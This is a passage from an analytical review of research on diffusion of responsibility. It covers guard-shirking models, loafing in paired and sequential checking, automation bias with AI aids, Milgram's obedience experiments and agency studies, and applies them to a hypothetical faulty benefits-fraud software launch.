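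Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each guard added takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the picture changes a good deal, and with a reduction of 5% the problem nearly disappears. The three sets of assumptions give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

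| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumptions, a second guard helps, and total effectiveness falls below that of a lone guard only when a fifth is added. Bunn thought the multiplying version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that each guard's effectiveness drops to zero once there are more than a handful. Bunn also pointed out that extra people can raise effort. Guards at some US plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might make each of them more willing to stay.

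Neither model is based on data. Bunn noted that nobody had published figures on how strongly guards affect one another, and suggested collecting them from exercises with mock attackers. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security system and found that shirking made it inefficient, but that it backfired because of faults that hit all guards at once, which shirking made more damaging. The third premise is that the loss of effort cancels the benefit of extra people, and the simulation is modest evidence that shirking alone is not enough to do this.

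Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the loss of effort from self-interest. An error occurs with probability *e*, and each of *n* team members misses it with a probability *m* that they choose. Watching more closely lowers *m* but has a cost, *c*(*m*). If everybody misses the error, everybody suffers a punishment *B*. Each member then minimizes

*e* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ × *B* + *c*(*m*ᵢ)

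When all the members are alike, they settle on the *m* for which *e* × *m*^(*n*−1) × *B* = −*c*′(*m*). Each person's chance of missing the error always rises as the team grows, but whether the team's chance, *m*^*n*, also rises depends on how much effort vigilance takes. If halving one's chance of missing an error always takes the same effort, then *c*(*m*) = *k* × ln(1/*m*) and the condition becomes *m*^*n* = *k*/(*eB*), so the team's chance does not depend on *n*. For example, if a lone checker would miss 30% of errors, two checkers would each miss about 55%, and together they would still miss 30%. Extra people make the team more reliable if each further halving takes more effort than the last, and less reliable if it takes less.

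As in the volunteer's dilemma, nobody in this model feels less responsible. The model also shows that a second checker could fail to improve safety, or could reduce it, even when everyone behaves sensibly, so only measurement can settle the third premise.

### Two people watching the same machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the loss with a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, had three jobs at once. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. Anyone who did not start within five seconds lost the chance, and the next chamber soon appeared. The system made 144 diagnoses in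 about 48 minutes. The researchers told participants that the automation was reliable but imperfect, although it never made a mistake.

Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation, behind a partition, was monitoring the same chambers, and the two were not allowed to talk. The researchers told these participants that they would be evaluated only as a pair, and that a fault caught by one person would count for both.

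People who worked alone made 112.3 full checks on average, and people with a partner made 84.6, about a quarter fewer. Pairs covered 125 diagnoses when a check by either partner counted, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Pairs were ahead for the first eight minutes or so, but people working alone then checked more as they gained practice, while those with a partner checked slightly less.

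The averages suggest that loafing cancelled only part of the gain from a second person, whereas Cymek and colleagues conclude that it can cancel all of it. Two people who each checked as often as the lone participants, independently of each other, would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain over one person, but 36 participants are too few to distinguish half the gain from none of it.

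In the questionnaire afterwards, people with a partner agreed much less strongly that they had been solely responsible for monitoring, which was accurate because they had shared the task. The two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated they had been or how liable they had felt for the task, even though checking was a quarter lower among people with a partner. This does not refute the second premise, because a small study with a four-point scale could easily miss a moderate difference.

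Cymek's next study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included automation failures for participants to find. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the pairs' combined results were again no better than those of people working alone. When two people check independently, a 25% loss for each cancels the benefit of the second checker only if a lone checker catches about 89% of failures. If a lone checker catches 70%, two people with the same loss would still catch 77% between them.

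In another group in the study, people worked with a partner but expected feedback on their individual performance after the session. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their pairs did better than single people. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier control-room experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, also found that expecting feedback reduced the loafing.

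This is the most useful result in the literature for the argument about missed checks. The participants who expected feedback had the same reason as the others to think that somebody else was checking, so that belief alone cannot explain the loss of checking. But they also expected somebody to know who had done what. This may have made them feel responsible for the task, or it may only have made them want a good score. Either would restore the checking, but the second would do so without making them feel more responsible.

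Skitka's experiment with simulated flights was larger, with 48 pairs and 48 single students. An automated aid announced events and recommended actions, but it overlooked six events and gave six wrong instructions. The map and gauges on the screen were always right, and the participants knew this. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid overlooked and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than single students on either measure. If the two members of a pair had missed events independently at the average rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 events on average.

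It is unclear how much of that shortfall was loafing. Only the student in the pilot's seat could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Skitka did not measure how much each student monitored, so distraction could explain as much of the shortfall as reliance on the other person. In a related NASA simulation, real pilots still made these errors in two-person crews, but the study included no lone pilots for comparison.

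Skitka also told some participants that they could verify the aid's messages and others that they must. The stricter instruction did not significantly reduce errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Warning participants about the specific mistakes people make with such aids did reduce how many of the aid's wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 to 2.59, but not how many events they missed. Assigning someone to check may therefore do little if nobody looks at whether they do it.

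A separate experiment in Skitka's report comes closer to the second premise. Among 39 students who worked alone with the aid, those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility missed more events, with a correlation of 0.44. Agreement correlated even more strongly with following wrong instructions. But the pattern was much the same for students who thought the aid made them more accurate. The students may have checked less because they trusted the aid, and agreed afterwards that it had taken the responsibility.

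### One check after another

In the benefits office, the engineer, the procurement officer and the caseworker would check in turn, weeks apart. Experiments on sequential checks are closer to this than experiments with two people at neighbouring screens, and their results are more favourable to adding a second person. The results depend heavily on whether the second person sees what the first one found.

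Cymek describes two experiments that she published with Dietrich Manzey in 2022, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. When the second checker could not see the first's ratings, neither loafed. When the second checker could see the ratings, and the first was highly reliable, the second did much less checking, missed more defects, and did not use the time saved to do better on the other jobs. The first checker kept up the effort, perhaps because somebody would be looking at the results. In both experiments, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

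Similarly, an older study by Conte and Jacobs found that people spent less time proofreading a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when a less reliable one had.

In the 2024 study, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise, while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred except in a small rectangle that moved with the mouse, so the software could record where each person looked and for how long. Only 32 of the 320 images contained an E.

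In the first experiment, with 60 people, the inspectors could not see each other's marks. In the second, with 57, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. These were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and absent from the last quarter, as if a good colleague had grown tired. The table gives the average number of targets found, out of nine, per block of 80 images in the first experiment and in the final block of the second.

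| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

When the marks were hidden, people in pairs showed no sign of loafing and searched for as long as people working alone. Together they found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person and about 64% expected for two independent inspectors. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent about seven seconds on each image, significantly less than the almost nine seconds first inspectors spent. But second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone, and the pairs still found nearly twice as many targets.

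The pairs also raised more false alarms than single inspectors. A second inspector who could see the marks raised very few, which could be a reason to show the marks where false alarms are expensive.

Differences in how well people did alone explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those from the control room. Lone inspectors found only 40% of the targets, so adding a second person would have helped unless each member of the pair fell to about 23%. In the control room, lone participants were already checking 78% of the diagnoses. They also had other jobs that needed their attention, so those working in pairs had something to gain by leaving a check to their partner.

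The results for pairs in the visible condition deserve some caution, because Cymek formed the pairs by combining the results of people who had never worked together. The second inspectors were responding to an imaginary colleague who had been perfect for most of an hour, while the real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector who saw a real colleague miss that many might have searched harder. But a procurement officer rarely sees the vendor's misses. She has an assurance of accuracy instead, and if she believes it, she is in the position of someone following a highly reliable partner.

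### When the first checker is a machine

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot called Panda. They analysed results from 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The robot moved a webcam over real boards but did not inspect anything. Students who worked with the robot saw red marks around every defect for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

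Students who worked with the robot found 3.3 of the five defects on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2 of the same five. The two groups spent the same time searching and uncovered the same share of each board, nearly all of it. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot moved the mouse over the defects but paid less attention to what it revealed. A manager who counted or timed the checks would not have noticed the difference.

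The missing defect has other possible explanations. People are worse at finding things that are rare, an effect well known from baggage screening. Students who worked alone had been finding unmarked defects throughout, while those with the robot had gone through 240 images that contained none. The students with the robot might have missed just as many if they had worked alone on boards that were nearly always sound. The researchers also recruited the two groups through separately advertised studies, one of which mentioned a robot, so different kinds of people may have signed up.

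Assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place, robot and student together found about 98% of the 96 defects, compared with about 80% for a student alone. Loafing, if that is what it was, reduced the number of defects the team found by one.

Some loss of effort after a reliable first check is also reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, describes someone reviewing an AI's draft of nine company figures. Looking up all nine takes 27 minutes, and a missed error leads to 10 hours of lost time. A full check is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27 minutes out of 600, or 4.5%. Someone who checks less because the first checker rarely errs may have judged this correctly. Checking less is a fault when people overestimate the first checker, or when an error harms somebody else, as it would the claimants.

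Studies of people working with AI software give mixed results. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) gave 239 people machine recommendations in a criminal justice task. People who first saw a run of correct recommendations did poorly when the machine later made a mistake. People who saw only an explanation with each recommendation were better at overriding the mistakes. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) found that a chatbot did not inherently increase loafing in seven brainstorming groups of four people. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend their own ideas. Brainstorming has little in common with checking, however, because each new idea adds something, while a repeated check usually does not.

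Working with a machine may also make people feel more responsible than working with another person. In the first study of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), with about 300 participants, people paired with an AI attributed more responsibility to themselves after a moral failure than people paired with another person (47.8 compared with 40.8). The study measured how people divide responsibility after something has gone wrong, and they may have felt differently beforehand. If they feel the same way during the work, however, a lapse in checking alongside a machine would need an explanation other than diffused responsibility.

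Professional checkers are also prone to automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers rated only 46% of the images correctly, down from 82%. The experiment cannot show whether sharing the task contributed to this bias.

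Hospital records are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists who read scans for blood clots in the lung. They agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases it called clear and 84% of the cases it flagged, and the time they spent on each scan stayed stable. The high agreement on clear scans could mean that the radiologists looked carefully and the AI was usually right, or that they barely looked. Given the robot experiment, the stable reading times are not very reassuring either.

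One way around the problem, tried in breast screening, is to have software read the scan separately. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites a UK trial in which AI replaced the second human reader, with equivalent performance and 46% less human reading. The presence of another reader does not make the software's own reading less thorough. But the two readers will sometimes disagree, and a person has to settle the disagreement. In several of the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews, the number of scans sent to arbitration more than doubled.

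### From student volunteers to an office

Nearly all of the paired-checking experiments used students or other young adults recruited through universities, in sessions of 50 to 90 minutes. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek calls the laboratory setting the main limitation of the robot study. Participants know that researchers are watching them, which is one of the conditions that prevent loafing, so the loss could be larger on a long shift with little feedback. In the control-room experiment, the gap widened even within 48 minutes. Professional skill, pride and the risk of losing a licence might make the loss smaller. Interviews about double-checking medicines describe reduced effort but don't measure it.

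The small samples also limit what the reassuring results can show. Cymek chose the sample size for the 2024 study to detect large differences between groups, so its finding of "no loafing" rules out only a large amount. A 10% loss in each person's effort could have gone unnoticed, though it would not have mattered much for the pairs, who were well ahead.

The experiments establish half of what the second premise requires. People who share a check with a partner working at the same time do less of it if nobody will look at their individual results. There is little support for the other half, that they do less because they feel less responsible. The control-room and robot studies found no significant difference in how liable or responsible people felt, and Skitka's correlation could reflect trust in the aid. Karau and Williams's account fits the same results without referring to feelings of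 responsibility.

The third premise holds only under particular conditions. Pairs did no better than single people when they worked at the same time, had other tasks to do, expected no individual feedback, and faced a check that one person could do fairly well alone. Pairs also did no better in Skitka's simulated flights, for reasons that remain unclear. When one person checked after the other, pairs did better than single people in all four experiments by Cymek and by Cymek and Manzey, including those in which the second person saw the first one's results and did less.

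The benefits case shares some of the unfavourable conditions. The procurement officer has forty other contracts, and if the letters go out without incident, nobody will ask which of the three people tested the software. But unlike her, every participant in the experiments had clear instructions to check, a tool for checking and time set aside to do it. Even the loafers in the control room fully checked 59% of the diagnoses. If the engineer, the officer and the caseworker had each independently had a 59% chance of running a test, there would have been only about a 7% chance that none of them did. Loafing on the scale seen in the laboratory can therefore explain a careless check, but does not easily explain the absence of any check.

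## Obedience, the agentic state and people who carry out one step

The bystander and loafing experiments mostly concern people of equal standing. Engineers, procurement officers and caseworkers also have superiors, and may stop treating an act as their own because a superior has asked for it. The main evidence for this comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. Most of them put one person under direct orders to hurt another, which is very different from work in a benefits office. A few divided the harmful task between two people, which is more like that work.

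### The shock experiment

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man drew lots with a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for the experimenters. The draw always made the recruit the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

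The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and gave him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, but the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent.

When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had no means of punishing a refusal, and the teachers knew they could keep their $4.50 whatever happened. Even so, 26 of the 40 (65%) went to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Psychology students who had read a description of the procedure expected about 1% to go that far. The teachers complied while plainly wanting to stop. Many sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 laughed or smiled nervously.

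The 65% figure is one of many. *The Obedience Experiments*, a review chapter, lists 19 conditions in which full obedience ranged from zero to 92.5%. In 11 of them, more people refused than obeyed. The rate was 40% when the learner sat in the same room as the teacher, and 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody continued to the end. The sex of the participants made no difference, and the sex of the authority may not matter either. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports a new experiment in which people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

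### What the agentic state is supposed to do

Milgram (1974), in *Obedience to Authority*, explained the results by a change in how people see themselves. In the agentic state, a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes, while in the autonomous state he sees himself as acting on his own. Milgram's argument for the two states is partly evolutionary. Groups whose members act together survive better, but members can do this only if they give up some control over their own conduct. Conscience therefore restrains a person's own impulses but not the acts a superior orders.

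Family, school and work prepare people to shift into the agentic state by rewarding compliance. The shift happens only if a person recognizes someone's right to direct him in that situation and sees himself as part of that authority's domain. Entering the domain voluntarily adds a sense of obligation. The orders must also fit the authority's role. For example, a captain may order a soldier into danger, but may not order him to embrace his girlfriend.

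Once in the state, the person attends closely to the authority and much less to the victim. He accepts the authority's account of what is going on. He feels responsible *to* the authority and no longer *for* the act, so that his pride and shame depend on how well he does the job. Embarrassment and his earlier promise to help also make it hard to leave, while the victim's cries create strain. Milgram summarized the outcome in a formula. The person obeys when

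*B* > *s* − *r*

where *B* is the strength of the forces that bind him, *s* is the strain, and *r* is the relief he gets by looking away, protesting without stopping, or telling himself that someone else is responsible. None of these has a unit of measurement, so the formula cannot yield a number.

The theory predicts that obedience will fall when the victim is closer or the authority is weaker, and results from the variants generally match this. For example, when an apparently ordinary volunteer suggested raising the shocks, only 4 of 20 people went along with him. But most theories of obedience would predict these results. A more distinctive prediction is that people who obey will feel less responsible than people who refuse, and will see the experimenter as responsible.

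### Up to a superior or across to a colleague

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who studied how people do harm without condemning themselves, distinguished two ways of shedding responsibility. In displacement of responsibility, a person treats the authority who gave the order as responsible for the act. Bandura thought diffusion of responsibility could happen when people divide up a task, decide as a group, or act together so that nobody can trace the harm to any one of them.

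Displacing responsibility, unlike diffusing it, requires someone else to accept it. One of Milgram's teachers, worried at 375 volts because the learner had gone quiet, asked the experimenter whether he accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and the teacher hurried through the remaining words to 450 volts.

In the benefits case, the procurement officer displaces responsibility if she thinks her director has approved the launch and will answer for it. She diffuses responsibility if she thinks several people are involved, so it is not especially her problem. The director could correct the first belief by telling her the approval depends on her test, but it is less clear who would notice the second.

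### Reading the questions while someone else presses the switch

One of the Yale variants split the teacher's job between the participant, who read out the word test, and a man working for the experimenters, who pressed the switches. Of 40 participants, 37 (92.5%) stayed until the end, compared with 65% of those who had to press the switches themselves. A gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such comparisons.

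According to Milgram, the participants excused themselves by saying that the responsibility belonged to the man who pulled the switch, whom they took for another volunteer. This fits the theory badly, because the agentic state is a relation to an authority. Under the theory, they should have placed the responsibility on the experimenter. In Bandura's terms, their excuse looks more like diffusion through the division of labour, and of all the obedience results it most resembles the cases of the engineer, the officer and the caseworker.

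But the variant does not show what caused the increase, because it changed several things at once. The reader was further from the harm, had a colleague to blame, watched that colleague obey, and could not be sure that walking out would stop the shocks. A colleague's behaviour can have a large effect by itself. In another variant, two fellow teachers refused to continue, one after the 150-volt shock and the other after the 210-volt shock, and only 4 of 40 participants then went to 450 volts. One of the seven reasons Milgram gave was that responsibility had been dispersed among the three teachers and fell on the participant when the other two withdrew. But the participant had also learned that refusing was possible and that nothing bad happened to people who refused. As in the smoke-filled room, the others' visible behaviour seems to have mattered more than their number.

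Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann made a cleaner comparison in their Australian study, *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles in the Milgram Obedience Paradigm* (1974). They split the chain at a different point, between a transmitter, who passed on the experimenter's orders, and an executant, who gave the shocks. The table shows the share of students in each role who obeyed to the end.

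| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 68% | 40% | 54% |
| Executant | 40% | 16% | 28% |

People were about twice as likely to pass on a harmful order as to carry one out. The difference appeared among both men and women, which makes it more convincing. However, women obeyed less often than men, which is unusual. Women and men obeyed equally often in Milgram's experiments at Yale, and *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) found the same in all but a couple of later replications.

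These results don't show that dividing a harmful task makes the harm more likely, because the victim gets the full series of shocks only if everybody in the chain complies. If transmitters and executants decided independently at Kilham and Mann's rates, both would comply in 0.54 × 0.28, or about 15%, of cases. On the same assumption, the Yale figures imply that a reader and an ordinary teacher would both continue in 0.925 × 0.65, or about 60%, of cases, compared with 65% for a teacher alone. An intermediary who nearly always complies is therefore a weak safeguard, but still adds some chance that someone will refuse.

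Dividing the labour makes matters worse only if the person at the switch also becomes more compliant because of the people further up the chain. Neither experiment tested this, because neither included people who did the whole job alone for comparison. The evidence therefore supports a loss of restraint in each intermediary, but not the third premise of the argument about missed checks, that the loss is large enough to cancel the benefit of having more people.

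A further variant shows that people can refuse to take part in harm without stopping someone else from doing it. Sixteen people declined to follow the ordinary volunteer's suggestions, and each time he took over the switches himself. Nearly all protested, and five physically held him back or tried to unplug the machine. In the other 11 sessions he reached 450 volts.

### Whether obedient people felt less responsible

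The distinctive prediction of the agentic theory has weak support, and some of the evidence against it comes from the 1974 book itself. An appendix reports how participants divided responsibility for the shocks:

| Share of responsibility given to | By people who obeyed | By people who refused |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 38% | 39% |
| Themselves | 36% | 48% |
| The learner | 25% | 13% |

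Participants who obeyed did assign themselves less responsibility than those who refused to continue. But they assigned no more to the experimenter, and instead placed the difference on the victim. They also answered after the experiment, when they had their own obedience to justify. In *Obedience and Responsibility* (1976), David Mantell and Robert Panzarella reported a German replication that found no relation between how far participants went in giving shocks and how much responsibility they accepted.

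Milgram supported the theory by reporting that obedient participants often said they had only done as they were told, and that they became visibly calmer once the experimenter had accepted responsibility. The second observation is better evidence because it concerns how people behaved during the session. It shows that some of them wanted to hand over responsibility, but not that they would have stopped if the experimenter had refused to take it.

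Another objection is that many participants saw through the deception. In a questionnaire about a year later, three-quarters said they had believed the shocks were painful, and about a fifth reported serious doubts. Milgram replied that people could have invented their disbelief later as an excuse, and that leaving out the doubters hardly changed the results. In the condition where the learner's protests came through the wall, 58% of the believers obeyed, compared with 62.5% of all participants.

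In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), Gina Perry and colleagues revisited an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's research assistants. In 18 of 23 conditions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who had doubts. Doubt therefore probably raised the obedience rates, though a rate of 58% among believers would still be remarkable.

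The archive recordings also show that the experimenter did not keep to his four prods. He argued, improvised and returned to people who had already refused, so part of what the study recorded as obedience was a response to persistent persuasion. Participants argued back, which is hard to reconcile with a state in which moral judgement is largely suspended. For *Normalizing Trust* (2017), Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 of the interviews that followed the sessions. Many obedient participants described the situation as uncomfortable but harmless, reasoning that the learner could not really have been in danger. These people had not so much given up responsibility for hurting him as come to believe that he would not be harmed, either by persuading themselves or by trusting the experimenter.

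### Following because one believes in the project

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have proposed an alternative called engaged followership. *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), which they wrote with Joanne Smith, argues that people in the experiments identified with the experimenter's scientific goals and actively did what they thought would serve those goals. On this account, people can do harm while feeling fully responsible, because they believe the cause is good.

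The three researchers tested the idea by asking social psychologists and students to read descriptions of the variants and estimate how far each would encourage people to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*, the researchers expected identification with the experimenter to go with obedience and identification with the learner to go with defiance. The estimates did predict the differences between variants, but they came from people who had read about the experiments, not from participants. Putting the learner in the same room would encourage identification with him, but it would also increase the strain described in the agentic theory, so both accounts can explain the result.

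A partial replication published in 2009 by the psychologist Jerry Burger gives the newer theory some further support. Burger stopped each session at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, and counted how many participants were ready to continue. In the base condition, 70% were. Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever* gives the comparable figure from the 1960s as 82.5%. Most of the people who passed that point in the original experiment continued to the end (26 of 33, if the 82.5% means 33 of 40 people). Alan Elms, who had worked on the original experiments, objects in *Obedience Lite* that stopping early removed much of the stress that made the findings interesting. This limitation is especially serious for the agentic theory, which is meant to explain why people persist under strain.

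Burger and two colleagues later examined the recordings and found that nobody continued after the fourth prod, which told participants they had no other choice. It is the only prod that is unmistakably an order, while the earlier ones appeal more to the needs of the experiment. Haslam and Reicher take the finding as evidence that people were cooperating and resisted being commanded. But only people who had already balked at the first three prods heard the fourth, so they were the most reluctant participants.

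Hollander and Turowetz also looked for engaged followership in the post-session interviews and found that obedient participants did not generally cite a commitment to science to explain why they obeyed. In an experiment by Blass, students watched a film of a man giving shocks and ranked six possible reasons for his behavior. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first and his right to give instructions a close second. Admiration for the experimenter and a wish to be like him came last. The value of the research, which is closer to Haslam and Reicher's idea, came fourth, though not significantly below the first three. Onlookers can be wrong about other people's motives, so this ranking is weak evidence on its own.

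### Timing the gap between an act and its outcome

People's statements about their own responsibility are unreliable, partly because they know which answer is respectable. A group of neuroscientists has tried to avoid this problem by measuring the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move, so researchers take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

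In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had women take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys, both of which sounded a tone. One key also gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the agent five cents. In some rounds the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander told her which key to press, and the commander and agent both earned the money for a shock. The results below are from the first experiment, which used data from 35 women.

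| | Average estimate of the delay | Responsibility they said they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, choosing freely | 437 milliseconds | 89% |
| Agent, following orders | 487 milliseconds | 41% |
| Commander, giving orders | 477 milliseconds | 81.5% |
| Commander, only watching | 475 milliseconds | – |

Following orders lengthened the agents' estimates by 50 milliseconds and more than halved the responsibility they reported. An earlier study by Caspar's group found the same pattern when the experimenter gave the orders. In this study the orders came from another volunteer, who would be the victim in a later round, so the effect does not depend on orders from an experimenter or a prestigious institution.

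The commanders said they felt highly responsible, but by the timing measure their sense of agency was no stronger than when they had only watched. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may know they ought to feel responsible and answer accordingly. They also raise a simpler possibility, that the measure depends on moving one's own hand and the commanders had only spoken. Under either explanation, the commanders did not gain the sense of agency that the agents lost.

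Caspar and other colleagues added intermediaries in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022). People who decided on a shock and people who relayed the decision did not differ in their sense of agency. In a brain-imaging study, regions associated with empathy also responded less to the victim's pain when participants decided on or relayed the shock than when they gave it themselves. This agrees with Kilham and Mann's finding that relaying an order is easier than executing it, and the weaker response to the victim's pain may be one reason.

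These studies are the best evidence that acting under orders lowers felt responsibility, but they show much less about how lower responsibility affects behaviour. Agents under orders had to comply, so their feelings could not change what they did. When participants could choose freely, they were not consistently harsher when ordering shocks than when pressing the key themselves. In the first experiment, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (about 32 out of 60, compared with 29). In the second, they ordered fewer (31, compared with 36). People also differ in how they respond to orders. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a later study from the same group, looks for a neural basis for keeping one's sense of agency under coercion.

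### The officer who received no order

A procurement officer might buy software without testing its accuracy, even though nobody told her to skip the test. The vendor has no authority over her, and her director has only told her to close forty contracts by the end of the month. Milgram allowed that a person can be in the agentic state without receiving a command, so she might be in it all month, attending to what her director wants and taking pride in finishing the contracts. It might never occur to her that judging the software's accuracy is her responsibility.

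That description is believable, but the theory adds little to it. The agentic state is meant to explain how people override a strong reluctance to do harm. The officer has no reluctance to override, because she does not know that any harm is coming. In the formula, *s* is zero, so even the mildest wish to get on with her work is enough to make her comply. An unpublished pilot study shows how little pressure people need in such conditions. According to Scientific American, the learner gave participants no feedback, and nearly everyone continued to the highest shocks. The officer likewise gets no feedback from the claimants during the trial month.

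The experimenter's role as an expert is more relevant. He told teachers who worried about the learner that the shocks might be painful but caused "no permanent tissue damage", and many seem to have relied on this. The vendor's assurance of accuracy plays the same role for the officer. But if she relies on it, the assurance has changed her belief about the software. She could still feel entirely responsible for honest claimants and sign the launch form with a clear conscience. Misplaced trust would then be enough to explain her decision, without displacement or diffusion of responsibility.

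Engaged followership predicts that she will work towards the agency's goal, but not whether she will test the software. That depends on what she takes the goal to be. If she believes in the agency's campaign against fraud, she may want to get the software running quickly. If she thinks the point of the campaign is to catch the right people, the same commitment is a reason to test it.

The officer approves the software and someone else sends the letters, much as a transmitter in the divided-task experiments hands an order to an executant. But the transmitters knew the victim was suffering and had to decide whether to go on. The officer would face that decision only if an analyst told her in the third week that the software divides quarterly pay by 13. The evidence suggests that she would then find it easier to let the launch proceed than to post the letters herself. The experiments therefore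 help more to explain why organizations carry on after somebody has found a fault, including when managers conceal what they know, than why nobody looked for one.

The caseworker is in a different position, because she may have a standing order, delivered through a screen, to send a letter for every flag. In one condition of the second experiment by Caspar and colleagues, a computer displayed an instruction that matched the commander's choice only half the time. The agents knew this and still had to obey. They rated their responsibility at 36%, about the same as when the instruction reflected the commander's choice (37%), and far below the 83% they reported when they could choose for themselves. So following an instruction can make people feel less responsible even when it doesn't express anyone's decision. That could discourage the caseworker from opening the payslips, although the agents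 in the experiment had nothing to check.

The agency could order the officer to run the test, but an order might not be enough if nobody checks that it is followed. In one of the Yale variants, the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone. Only 9 of 40 participants obeyed to the end, and some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered while telling him that they were following the procedure. Their disobedience was humane, but it shows that an absent authority can have only loose control over what people do. A written rule that nobody follows up is also an instruction from an absent authority, and the officer might sign a record of a test that never took place.

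## Shared and delegated decisions, including decisions shared with machines

Economists have studied shared responsibility among people who, unlike Milgram's participants, face no pressure from an authority. They use games in which players choose between money for themselves and a better outcome for somebody else. Players know the consequences of each choice, acting well costs a stated sum, and experimenters can ask players what they expect the others to do. By contrast, a student who stays in her room while someone else has a seizure may be confused, frightened or convinced that help is on its way, and it is hard to say what she would have lost by getting help.

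### When one selfish choice is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the killing of mice. They read that each mouse was young and healthy and would live for about two years if saved, and watched a video of mice being gassed. Their choices had real consequences. They learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment.

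Some participants decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight about eight mice. Each group member chose whether to take the €10 without knowing what the others were doing, and if even one member took it, all eight mice died. Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of people in groups. Every group had at least one member who took it, so none of the groups' mice survived.

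The rule explains nearly all of that outcome. If people in groups had refused as often as people deciding alone, all eight members of a group would have refused less than 1% of the time (0.54^8). Sharing the decision raised the proportion of people who did not refuse from 46% to 59%.

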